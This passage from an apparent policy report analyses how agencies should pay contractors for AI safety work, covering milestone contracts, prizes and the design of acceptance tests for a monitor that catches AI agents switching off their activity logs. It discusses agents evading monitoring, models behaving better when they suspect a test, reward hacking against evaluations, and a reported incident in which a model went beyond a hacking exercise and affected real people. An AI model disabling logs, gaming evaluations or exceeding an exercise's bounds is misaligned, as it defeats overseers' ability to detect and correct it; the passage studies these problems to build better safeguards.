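Many other studies have found little or no distortion. In their review, Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming the others. A study of American health plans found that performance pay had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded parts of care. Workers who installed windshields for a piece rate had to redo bad installations at their own expense, so they had a reason to be careful.

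Hong and colleagues suspect that distortion is small in many studies because the boss can see the unrewarded work and both sides expect to keep working together. Two of their examples support this. An earlier output bonus in one of the same five factories covered tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality didn't fall. When an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline, their reports arrived much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, didn't change in quality, but their anonymous reports to the authors got slightly shorter.

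The difference between unverifiable and unobservable work therefore matters in practice for a safety contract. A program manager who can tell whether a red team is imaginative, and who will choose the teams for the next phase, gives the team a reason to stay imaginative even if no payment depends on it. Nobody can give that incentive for work whose quality won't show for years. The factories with secret inspectors are the better guide for that work, but the agency has no inspectors to hire.

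University researchers probably resemble safety researchers more than clockmakers do. De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, studied a natural experiment in which professors faced stronger incentives to do research. They moved effort from teaching to research, as the theory predicts. But weaker researchers also tended to leave, and they tended to be weaker teachers too. The shift in effort would lower the quality of teaching, while the departures would raise it, so an agency that looks only at how its current contractors react will miss part of a payment's effect. If people who build good monitors are also good at finding unknown dangers, paying well for monitors may attract better searchers, even though it gives them less reason to search.

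### Do the premises hold for safety teams?

None of these studies gives a value of γ for an AI safety team, so the official has to estimate it. The two tasks probably compete strongly for people. The researcher who can work out why the monitor missed fifteen attempts is likely to be the one who would notice that agents can avoid the log, and a small contractor can't hire a second such person within six months. Competition for a fixed number of processors is easier to reduce, because the agency can pay for more or reserve some for the search.

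The team's own motivation, *k*, is also fixed in the model, which may be too optimistic. Many safety researchers presumably chose the field because they worry about AI, and they could take a large payment for the score as a sign that the agency doesn't care about the rest. Suppose that doubling *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 cuts *k* from 0.6 to 0.2. Even with γ at zero, the value of the work then falls from 2.4 to 1.8.

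Generous pay can also improve quality, even when pay doesn't depend on it. Hong and colleagues cite one study in which a high piece rate led workers to improve quality that earned them nothing, and another in which a high flat wage improved the quality of data entry without changing the quantity. They caution that some of the studies in their review used temporary or irregular workers. A milestone payment also goes to an organization, whereas the factory bonus went to individual workers. A director can keep staff pay from depending on the milestone by paying everyone a salary, at least until the organization runs short of cash.

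Sometimes the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, which would make γ negative. A team that stages a hundred attempts to switch off an activity log will learn a lot about how agents evade monitoring, and this should help its search. At γ = −0.2, increasing *b* from 0.3 to 1.2 raises *h* from about 0.69 to 0.88. This benefit is most plausible early on, when every attempt teaches the team something. Most of the money is at stake later, as the team goes from 85 catches to 90, and that step may only involve two weeks of adjusting the alarm's sensitivity, which teaches very little.

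How much money the agency should tie to the score also depends on who will own the monitor. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food restaurants run by franchisees, who pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, with company-owned ones, whose managers typically get no bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to look after it, even when the reward for selling today is strong. Similarly, a contractor that keeps the monitor and hopes to sell it has a reason to write code that will still work next year. If the agency will own the code, it should tie less money to the score.

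### Rewards for AI systems are a separate problem

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same theory to AI, treating the reward that designers give an AI system as its pay. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they struggle to reward it for letting other drivers merge. As with the teacher, they may do better to reward quick arrival less than they could. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite other economists' example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which tempts them to recommend unnecessary repairs.

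They also explain why people and machines respond differently. Someone paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract never mentions vases. The carrier knows that a court might award damages, that their reputation could suffer, and that breaking things is wrong. A robot rewarded only for boxes will knock the vase over. In the worked example's terms, the robot's *k* is zero unless its designers give it another value. Human teams bring many unwritten obligations to a contract, but these protect vases better than they protect imaginative red-teaming, because everyone can agree that a vase is broken.

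Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and prove, under their assumptions, that an AI agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out. They also argue that tools make this worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If half of the pairs do, an agent with 10 tools has at least 32 aspects of quality to evaluate, and one with 20 tools has at least 115. The main result isn't very surprising, because they assume that the agent has a fixed budget of effort, so its tasks always compete for it, and that the evaluation partly drives the agent's behavior. The result also applies to AI systems that developers have optimized against an evaluation, so it would be weak evidence about a nonprofit with a government contract.

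### When AI agents do the measured work

Contractors now use AI agents for much of their work, and the agents do some of it much better than the rest. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable result and its performance on open-ended ones.

Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents. Each paper's question went to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the agents' papers scored 2 and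 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws during the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

This is a small test. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with an OpenAI model and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, and the team plans to test some of them. The gap could close, but for now it matches the divide between measured and hard-to-verify work worryingly well.

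None of these papers discusses milestone contracts, so what follows is an inference. If agents make measured work easier, a payment that used to be sensible becomes too strong. In the worked example with γ at 0.5 and *b* at 0.6, the team split its effort evenly, 0.4 and 0.4. If the *m*² part of the cost is halved and nothing else changes, measured work rises to 1.2 and the search falls to zero, exactly as if the agency had doubled the payment. The agency could restore the old split by cutting the rate to 0.4, but it would have to know that the work had become easier, and the contractor has no reason to mention it.

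The outcome is much better if agents also free up the senior researchers' time. Suppose an agent can stage the attempts, run them overnight and fix the monitor's bugs while the researchers do something else. The two tasks then hardly compete for their time. With the lower cost and γ at zero, the same payment of 0.6 buys 1.2 units of measured work, the search stays at 0.6, and the total value is 3.0 instead of 1.2. Whether this happens depends on how much supervision the agents need, and an official can ask the contractor who will be doing what. Raising the milestone from 90 catches to 98 would make it hard again, but it could also use up the time the agents saved.

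Meeting a milestone is also weaker evidence of a good team when the measured work is cheap. When building a working monitor took six months of skilled labor, a contractor that built one had probably also shown some judgment about AI agents. A contractor that builds one mainly by running an AI agent has shown much less, so its score is worse evidence about whether to trust its search. An official who sets a price in January for a milestone due in December also has to guess how cheap the work will be by then.

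## Choosing whether to pay for effort, events or results

Under cost reimbursement, the agency pays whatever the work turns out to cost, usually with a fee on top, so officials don't have to guess a milestone's cost in advance. The agency could instead pay a fixed sum after an agreed event, such as a test or a design review, or pay only if the test goes well.

Suppose everyone expects the log monitor to cost $300,000 and gives it an even chance of catching 90 of the 100 staged attempts. If failure earns nothing, success has to earn $600,000 for the contractor to break even on average. Leaving out fees, the contractor's gain or loss is then:

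| What the agency pays for | Monitor passes | Monitor fails | Monitor passes but costs $360,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort: whatever the work costs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An event: $300,000 once the test is over | 0 | 0 | −$60,000 |
| A result: $600,000 for 90 catches | +$300,000 | −$300,000 | +$240,000 |

Payment for an event puts the risk of going over budget on the contractor, but not the risk that the idea fails. That suits research fairly well, since a team has more control over its spending than over what it discovers. Payment for a result puts both risks on the contractor. The agency still expects to spend $300,000 on average, and only a team that believes in its idea will sign. But the team also has to find $300,000 it can afford to lose, which probably rules out most small nonprofits. Large firms can misjudge these risks too, as Boeing did when it agreed to build a crewed spacecraft for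 NASA at a fixed price.

Cost reimbursement deters a different group, commercial firms. According to DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements*, slides for a June 2026 course, these firms avoid defense work partly because cost-based pricing requires special accounting systems and audits. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes two Army projects in which newcomers to defense work struggled with these rules. In one of them, the main contractor eventually bought the newcomer. An AI company with no government business might well decide that a $300,000 contract isn't worth a new accounting system.

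### Why complex projects suit cost-based contracts

The best argument for paying a contractor's costs is that plans change. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models a buyer who orders something custom-made, such as a building. The buyer decides how detailed a design to pay for, and whether to pay a fixed price or the builder's costs plus a fee.

Under a fixed price, the builder keeps whatever it saves, so it builds more cheaply. But if the plans turn out to be wrong, the builder won't do extra work without extra pay, and the two sides haggle over how much. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer asks for the change and pays for it.

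*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) uses a simplified version of the model. In slightly different notation, let *p* be the chance that the plans need changing, *L* the extra value the two sides lose by renegotiating a fixed price, and *E* the extra cost of building without a fixed price. For a given design, cost-plus is better when *pL* is greater than *E*. If the monitor would cost $50,000 more under cost-plus, and a dispute over changes would destroy $100,000 of its value, cost-plus is better when the chance of a change is above one half. That chance would be well below one half for a repeat of a familiar evaluation, but could easily be above it for a new interpretability method.

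The buyer can lower *p* by paying for a more detailed design, but each improvement costs more when the project is complex. Bajari and Tadelis therefore concluded that buyers should use a thorough design and a fixed price for simple projects, and a less complete design with reimbursement of the contractor's costs for complex ones.

Building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 fit this pattern. Bajari and colleagues report that private owners negotiated 44% of their nonresidential projects and opened only 18% to competitive bidding. Negotiated contracts are usually cost-plus, and owners were more likely to negotiate when a project was complicated. Public bodies, whose rules strongly favor competition, used bidding for 97% of their building projects. Bajari and colleagues suggest that this makes complex public projects less efficient. But private owners' choices are only indirect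 evidence that they chose well.

Safety research is complex in their sense, because a full specification would be extremely long, if anybody could write it. But the model also assumes that the buyer will recognize a change worth asking for. That is easier for the owner of a building, who can see a misplaced wall, than for an agency that funds a search for unknown dangers. The agency may not notice that the team is looking in the wrong place, and under cost reimbursement it will keep paying the bills. The usual safeguard is to fix the fee, as in DARPA's *Baseline Model Contract (Large Business)*, so that the contractor earns no extra profit by spending more. This removes one reason to waste money but gives the team no reason to think harder. An official who chooses cost reimbursement therefore needs a program manager who can judge the work as it happens.

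### How DARPA pays for events

DARPA usually takes a middle course between paying for effort and paying for results in its other transactions. It tells officials to tie each payment to an observable technical event on the program's critical path, typically one per quarter. The event can be a key test, design review or demonstration. Submitting a report is not enough by itself, although the final report may form part of the last milestone.

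The two sides negotiate each payment at the start, based on a good-faith estimate of the effort needed to reach the event. DARPA's *Other Transaction for Prototypes*, a sample agreement from 2024, requires payments to reflect the full cost of reaching each milestone. A milestone that matters a lot for safety but costs little to reach will therefore earn the contractor little.

Officials can choose between two versions:

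- With fixed milestones, the contractor receives the agreed amount whatever it actually spends. The amount for a future milestone can change only if the work changes.
- With expenditure-based milestones, the contractor also receives the agreed amount for each milestone, but about once a year the two sides compare total payments with total spending and adjust the later amounts.

Neither version allows retroactive changes to a milestone. DARPA's example of expenditure-based payment is a $6 million project with twelve quarterly milestones that start at $500,000 each. Suppose the team spends $600,000 in each of the first four quarters, leaving it $400,000 short. At the annual review, DARPA could raise the next four payments to $600,000 and cut the last four to $400,000. This helps a team that is short of cash, but the team must still finish the job for $6 million unless DARPA wants additional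 work. DARPA says it is a misconception that such an agreement is a cost-reimbursement contract.

The annual review is also useful when AI agents suddenly reduce the cost of some of the work. The contractor keeps the savings under fixed milestones, but with expenditure-based milestones the low spending shows up in the accounts, and the program manager can propose more ambitious work for the remaining money.

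DARPA also combines the approaches. For a national center that will make advanced microchips, it pays 90% of the costs monthly and withholds 10% until the contractor completes key milestones. The contractor had large equipment and staff bills unrelated to technical achievement. A safety team that has to rent thousands of processors before it can run an experiment is in a similar position, so a 10% holdback may suit it better than a $3 million payment at the end.

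### Success without a working technology

DARPA tells officials that a milestone can be a "success" even if the technology didn't work. It still wants them to pay if the contractor did everything necessary to prepare for a test and the test failed. So if the milestone is to run the hundred staged attempts, a contractor whose monitor catches only 40 of them can earn the full $300,000.

This solves the problem of negative results. A contractor that is paid the same amount whatever the result can admit in month four that its approach is hopeless. It has no financial reason to tune the monitor to the test, and it can try risky ideas. DARPA's course includes a program to develop small rockets in which SpaceX's tests failed, but DARPA credits the program with helping the company into later government-funded projects. That is one example, chosen by the agency, and most contractors whose tests fail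 presumably don't go on to succeed as SpaceX did.

The rule's weakness is the phrase "all the necessary effort". A lazy team and an unlucky team may both deliver a monitor that catches 40 attempts, and someone at DARPA has to decide which team made the effort. A good program manager may be able to tell, but would struggle to prove it in court.

DARPA applies a stricter standard when it decides whether a prototype can move directly into production. An official must determine in writing that the project met its technical goals, satisfied the success metrics in the agreement, or produced a particularly favorable or unexpected result. A contractor that earned every payment may therefore not receive the much larger follow-on contract.

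### The I-STAR example

The course ends its lesson on milestones with an example called I-STAR, a program to design, build and test military prototypes. It has 13 milestones over 36 months. The government pays $110 million, and the contractor contributes $15 million in cash and $10 million in equipment. Grouped by type, the public payments are:

| Event | Milestones | Public payment |
|---|---|---|
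| Kickoff | 1 | $0.9 million |
| Design and test-readiness reviews | 4 | $23.4 million |
| Technical meetings | 4 | $37.2 million |
| Checkout and delivery of the prototypes | 2 | $25.8 million |
| Prototype testing | 1 | $12.2 million |
| Final report | 1 | $10.4 million |

The technical meetings are the largest item. The money funds the work done between meetings, but to earn it the contractor has to hold the meeting, describe its progress on risks and testing, and update its plans. The government has agreed to pay $87.4 million, or 79% of its share, for milestones that come before the testing milestone. To complete the testing milestone, the contractor has to finish the tests, record the data and start analyzing it. None of the 13 milestones requires the prototypes to reach any level of performance, so the contractor could earn the full $110 million even if its prototypes failed every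 test.

I-STAR is a teaching example, and a real agreement would have a longer description of the work. Under its schedule, the contractor and the government settle the entry and exit criteria for later reviews as they go, and those criteria could include performance. Still, I-STAR's listed criteria don't mention any technical metrics, even though DARPA tells applicants that milestones should relate directly to them.

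A milestone can fit both the schedule and the guidance if it requires the contractor to measure the metric but not to reach a particular value. In the monitor contract, the agency would pay for running the hundred attempts under agreed conditions and handing over every result. The program manager would then use the score at the go/no-go review. This is a better model for safety research than either I-STAR or an all-or-nothing payment at 90 catches, because the agency gets the score and the contractor has no reason to hide a bad one to protect the milestone payment.

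Using the next phase as the reward doesn't remove the pressure on the score. If the next phase is worth $3 million, a contractor that expects the program manager to look only at the score will care more about the ninetieth catch than it would if only a $300,000 payment were at stake. The program manager has to convince contractors that other things count too, such as an imaginative search or an honest account of a failure. In the last phase, with no next phase to win, the only incentives to do well are reputation, a possible production contract and the team's own motivation.

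The Defense Department's records don't show how often milestone agreements have produced something useful. The department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that the department doesn't know how many of its prototype agreements led to production. The department's 2023 data listed 48 standard production contracts that grew out of such agreements, but only seven were actually standard production contracts. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request. GAO's review doesn't cover research agreements, for which production would be a poor measure of success.

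Officials also told GAO that these agreements can give them less insight into costs than standard contracts, and that some let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent. In one of the 18 weapons programs that GAO examined, the Army canceled a new howitzer after its upgraded turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology rather than the type of agreement. An official who picks the right payment rule will still fail if the method being paid for doesn't work.

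### A European proposal to pay for results

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a policy brief from the economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the European Union pay for results. It argues that AI companies invest too little in safety because they keep most of the gains from more capable models but bear only part of the harm the models cause. The EU would publish a series of safety milestones and pay a set reward to the first developer whose model reached each one. All developers could then compete for the next. Economists call this pull funding, because the money comes only after the result, while push funding, such as a research grant, pays for the work as it is done.

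The proposal would measure general performance as well as safety, because a model that refused to answer anything would be safe but useless. For safety, teams of testers would try to make the model misbehave, and others would judge how far they had succeeded. For performance, Rehse and colleagues suggest public contests like Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which models produced them.

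Rehse and colleagues expect the combined safety measure to be hard to game because different testers will try different things. That holds only if the testers tend to miss different weaknesses. Suppose each of five teams has an even chance of finding a particular weakness. If their chances are independent, all five miss it about 3% of the time. If all five rely on the same published attacks, they may all miss it half the time. A developer can also train its model against those attacks in advance. The measure is likely to be hard to game only if the funder continues to recruit testers with new methods and keeps their attacks secret until the test.

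A race also rewards luck. If ten developers enter models that each resist 85% of attacks, and the reward goes to the first model to resist at least 90 of 100 attacks, each has about a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 65%. A larger test would mostly fix this, but the funder has to plan for it, and for developers who want to enter again every week.

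The other hope behind the proposal is that safety will improve along a predictable path. Developers found that models generally improve predictably as they add data and parameters, a pattern known as a scaling law, and this made investors willing to spend billions. Rehse and colleagues think milestones could encourage developers to look for a similar path for safety, though they don't say that anyone has found one.

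It may not exist for the dangers that matter most, because a scaling law predicts performance on data that doesn't react to the model, whereas attackers change their methods when a defense improves. A steady rise from 85% to 95% in a defense's success rate against last year's attacks may not predict much about its success against next year's. Factual accuracy, which Rehse and colleagues use as their example, probably has a better chance of improving predictably. But customers already pay for accurate answers, so a public reward for accuracy could easily go to work that companies would have done anyway.

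#### Asking developers how much they need

The proposal includes a clever way to set the reward. The EU would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first. Because developers have a reason to exaggerate, the EU would also ask how much they would pay for an advanced processor. It would then offer each developer processors at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. Ideally, the developer receiving the offer would have to buy.

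The idea is that a developer with expensive plans needs a large reward and also values processors highly. Suppose a firm that really needs €20 million values a processor at €30,000. If it claims to need €40 million, the EU matches it with a firm that values processors at €45,000, and the first firm loses €15,000 on each processor it has to buy.

Whether this deters a firm from exaggerating depends on how many processors it has to buy. If exaggerating raises the reward by €5 million and the firm has a 10% chance of winning, it gains €500,000 on average, so the EU would have to make it buy at least 34 processors. A firm is discouraged from understating mainly because it might win a smaller reward. Rehse and colleagues say that the opposite holds when a firm understates, but the opposite of buying an overpriced processor is buying a cheap one, which a firm would be glad to do.

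Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to understand the survey and that they might collude. Both problems are serious when only a handful of companies can build leading models, since there may be no similar firm to match each one with. As a fallback, they suggest setting the reward on the high side when in doubt, which may be more useful than the survey.

By contrast, the European Commission's AI Office hired its consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to do specified work. That makes sense for an office that needs advice about new models before anyone can describe a solution.

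### Prizes and advance market commitments

The ZEW scheme is essentially a series of prizes. Rehse and colleagues cite DARPA's Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, and credit it with several breakthroughs. They also cite the advance market commitment that funders used for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. Such a commitment is a promise to buy a product at a guaranteed price if somebody develops it.

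A prize for the best log monitor pays the winner even if nobody installs it. With an advance market commitment, an agency might instead promise the developer $10,000 for each of the first 500 hospitals to install a monitor that passes an agreed test. The developer could then earn up to $5 million, but only if hospitals want the tool. Their decisions add a check that the test doesn't provide, although hospitals are more likely to notice that a monitor is annoying than that it misses rare attacks.

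Both kinds of pull funding need a target that the funder can state years ahead. Clancy and colleagues contrast a vague target, "work to improve pandemic preparedness", with a specific one, a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. The vague target is good enough for a grant. If a large reward depended on it, the funder could declare that a good result fell short and keep the money, and a court would struggle to overrule it. Developers would foresee this and invest less, which is the hold-up problem again.

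DARPA's sample agreement for small businesses shows how little protection a contractor might have. It limits damages to the amount DARPA has already paid when the dispute arises. Read literally, that clause would set the limit at zero in an agreement with a single payment at the end.

Even a precise target doesn't help if the science isn't ready. In 2007, Congress required American fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of two kinds of ethanol. Clancy and colleagues report that ethanol from corn, which producers already knew how to make, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and regulators repeatedly lowered its targets. An agency could reasonably promise to buy better versions of monitors that already work. If it promised to buy a reliable test of whether a model is hiding its intentions, it might attract nobody, or attract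 people who can pass the agency's checks without building a reliable test.

Pull funding therefore needs a known target, but a known target isn't enough. Pull funding also works best when the official doesn't know which team is most likely to succeed, and when several teams can afford to try and fail. Rivals for a prize also have a reason to keep promising methods secret, which is a drawback in safety research. Rehse and colleagues suggest that the EU could require developers to publish every model they build under the program, but people can't always tell from a published model how its developer made it safer.

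If the official can describe the problem but not the solution, Clancy and colleagues' framework suggests paying for work on that problem. If the official can describe neither, they can choose capable people and let them decide what to do. Those people's interests may differ from the public's, so it makes sense to start small. DARPA has a similar program for early ideas, which has standard terms and pays up to $300,000 for one person's work for a year.

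### Matching the payment rule to the work

An agency can use different payment rules in different phases of one project, for example by paying costs while a team explores and paying for events once the team has something to test. The table gives a starting point for the seven kinds of deliverable in the earlier table and for a tool that is ready for wider use. These recommendations are judgments based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested them on a set of safety contracts.

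| Safety work | What to pay for | When this makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Software proof | The result, or a prize if many teams could do it | The theorem covers the risk that the agency cares about |
| Robustness score | A completed test, with the score used at the go/no-go review | Independent testers bring new attacks; a prize is possible if the threat is stable |
| Interpretability tool | Costs at first, then tests on models with planted faults | A program manager can follow the research |
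| Evaluation suite | Events: a trial run, a check by another team, delivery | The agency has named the dangers and the models to test |
| Safety argument for a frontier model | A completed independent review, whatever the verdict | The reviewer is free to reject the argument |
| Negative result | A completed experiment, whatever the outcome | The agency approved the method beforehand |
| Search for unknown risks | Costs, or a grant to people chosen for their judgment | The team keeps a full log and the agency can redirect it |
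| Proven tool that few organizations use | Each installation, through an advance market commitment | The test is reliable and users can tell whether the tool helps |

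## Writing and testing an acceptance criterion for safety

Most of these payment rules depend on a test that somebody has to write. A criterion such as "catches at least 90 of 100 staged attempts" leaves open who stages the attempts, whether the contractor has seen them, and what happens when the two sides disagree about a particular attempt. It also sets no limit on false alarms, so a monitor that raises the alarm every second would pass.

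### Seven steps for drafting the test

An official can draft a better criterion in seven steps. For the log monitor, they might go like this:

1. Name the risk in words that an outsider would understand. An AI agent switches off its activity log and then does damage that nobody can trace.
2. State the claim that the deliverable should support, and where it applies. On the agency's own computers, the monitor catches at least four in five such attempts within a minute.
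3. Choose a test that would probably come out badly if the claim were false. It helps to imagine the laziest product that could pass. Here that is the constant alarm, so the test needs ordinary sessions as well as staged attempts.
4. Fix the baseline and the threshold. The baseline is the score of something that already exists, such as a simple rule that raises an alarm when the log stops growing. If that rule catches 88 attempts, a monitor that catches 90 is hardly worth $300,000. (ARIA, a British research agency, asks for baselines and forecasts.)
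5. Name the independent evaluator, and pay it from a separate budget. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, uses independent testing in this way.
6. Keep the scored test material hidden. The contractor gets practice examples of the same kind, and the evaluator keeps the rest until the contractor has handed over its final version.
7. Say what happens in a dispute: which record decides the matter, who reads it, how quickly, and whether the contractor gets another try.

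The passing score has to be higher than the claimed catch rate, because luck affects the score. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that it catches at least about 84% of attempts like these. That is enough to support a claim that it catches 80%.

The limit on false alarms depends on how rare real attempts are. If the agency runs 10,000 sessions a day and a real attempt happens once a week, a false alarm rate of 1% means about 100 false alarms a day, and the staff will soon stop reading them. At that rate, a test with only 100 ordinary sessions would produce no false alarms more than a third of the time, so the evaluator needs many more ordinary sessions than staged attempts.

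Retests need care too because, like extra entrants in a prize competition, they create more chances to pass by luck. For a monitor that catches 85% of attempts, a second, separate test raises the chance of passing at least once from about 10% to 19%. If the contract instead combines the two results and requires 180 catches out of 200, the retest raises that chance by less than one percentage point. An honest contractor that was unlucky the first time can still try again.

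Wang and Huang derive an index that could help with the third step, although they designed it for the rewards that developers give AI systems. In its simplest form, the drafter divides each quality's weight in the test by the weight it deserves. Suppose the agency cares equally about catches, false alarms and clear explanations, but the test counts only catches. The ratio is then three for catches and zero for the other two, so the agency can expect the contractor to neglect those two. Designers can often calculate the test's weights exactly for an AI system, whereas an official would have to estimate them for a contract. Even a rough estimate would expose the constant alarm.

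### A machine-checked proof

For example, a program might decide which files an AI agent may change. If the agency wants to stop agents from altering their own logs, it could ask for a proof that the program prevents this.

- Weak criterion: the contractor delivers a machine-checked proof that the program is correct.
- Stronger criterion: the evaluator runs the proof checker and confirms two theorems, that the program refuses every request to change a protected file and that it grants every request on a permitted list. The proof relies on no assumptions beyond a published list. The evaluator has written 20 faulty versions of the program in advance, and at least 19 of them violate one of the theorems. A separate team then attacks the running software for two weeks, including the parts without proofs, and finds no way to change a protected file.

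The second theorem is there because a program that refuses everything would satisfy the first, just as a program that leaves data unchanged would satisfy the theorem about the compression library.

AI has greatly reduced the human work needed to write the proofs themselves. Amazon's hardest Cedar proof took 18 person-days by hand. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than two. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

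Fermat's theorem was an unusually convenient target, though, because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Nobody has a statement like that for "agents can't hide what they did", so the official has to decide which files to protect. The log is an obvious choice, but an agent could also hide its actions by changing the program that writes the log or the clock that dates the entries. An AI model can suggest more files for the list, and the proof checker can confirm that the program protects every file on it. Neither can establish that the list is complete, because that depends on what agents might do and which of those actions the agency objects to.

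Cheap proofs change what an agency should order. It can ask for proofs of parts that contractors used to leave out, such as the header reader that crashed the compression library. It can also spend less on the proof and more on people to debate what the theorem should say. The 20 faulty programs test the theorem itself. If the theorem holds for a version that lets an agent edit the log, it is missing a requirement, and the agency finds out before paying.

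### A bound on a model's failure rate

No theorem covers the behavior of a large AI model in ordinary use, so the agency has to test a sample. Take the claim that an agent tries to switch off its log in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance has to be at most 5%:

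(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

"95% confidence" here means that if the agent really failed in 1 in 1,000 tasks or more, a test of this size would come out clean at most 5% of the time. The numbers grow quickly:

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with at most one failure | Grading time for the no-failure test, at five minutes per trial |
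|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 250,000 hours |

A quarter of a million hours is about 125 years of full-time work, so a model would have to do the grading. Graders make mistakes, and one that misses half the failures doubles the number of trials needed.

The limit on the failure rate should depend on how much the agency uses its agents. If they do a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about a thousand failures daily, and a rate of 1 in a million would mean about one. If each failure is a nuisance that someone can fix the next day, 3,000 trials may be enough. If one failure could be a disaster, the agency probably can't afford a test that would show the failure rate is low enough, and the contract should pay for another layer of protection instead.

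Requiring a perfect score can fail good contractors. An agent that fails in only 1 in 10,000 tasks, ten times better than the limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure in 4,742 trials gives the agency the same confidence and raises that contractor's chance of passing to 92%. The contract has to set the number of trials beforehand, because a contractor that may add trials after seeing a failure could keep going until the results happen to pass.

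- Weak criterion: the agent doesn't switch off its log in any of 3,000 test tasks.
- Stronger criterion: after the contractor hands over the final version, the evaluator draws 4,742 tasks at random from a record of the agency's real work. The agent tries to switch off or alter its log in at most one of them. The evaluator also reports how the agent behaves in 500 tasks designed to tempt it, with no effect on payment.

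The weak version requires enough trials but could still provide little evidence of safety. A contractor might write 100 tasks and reword each one 30 times. If the agent treats all the rewordings of a task alike, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 100, which supports a failure-rate limit no tighter than about 3%.

### When the test differs from real use

Suppose that 1% of the agency's real tasks are emergencies, in which the agent has urgent orders and little supervision, and that the test contains none. If the agent switches off its log in half of those emergencies, its overall failure rate is 1 in 200, five times the limit, yet it can still pass the test without a single failure. More trials of the same kind won't help. Drawing test tasks from records of the agency's real work helps, though those records can't include uses that arise later.

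AI models, unlike brake pads, may recognize a test and behave differently in it. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass three million trials without revealing how it behaves at work. If it mistakes one test in ten for real work, only about 300 of 3,000 trials are informative, and they support a failure rate limit of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. The evaluator generally doesn't know which trials were informative, or whether any were.

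A recent case shows how hard it is to tell afterwards why models do better on a safety test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being evaluated. A contract with a milestone of "fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5" would pay the contractor whichever explanation is right.

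Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, had raised this possibility as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6.

An evaluator can run the same task twice, once in a setting that looks artificial and once in a setting copied as closely as possible from real work. If the agent behaves worse in the realistic setting, the artificial test made it look safer than it is. Equally good behavior in both is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognized the realistic setting as a test too.

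### Goodhart's law

The saying about measures that become targets goes back to Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a contractor has the hundred staged attempts, builds 20 versions of the monitor and submits the one that scores best on them. If each version has a true catch rate of 85% and their scores vary independently, the best score will average about 91%, which is enough to pass. On new attempts, that version would still catch about 85%. Each score is a fair measure until the contractor uses it to choose a version, so the evaluator should keep the scored attempts hidden and test only one version.

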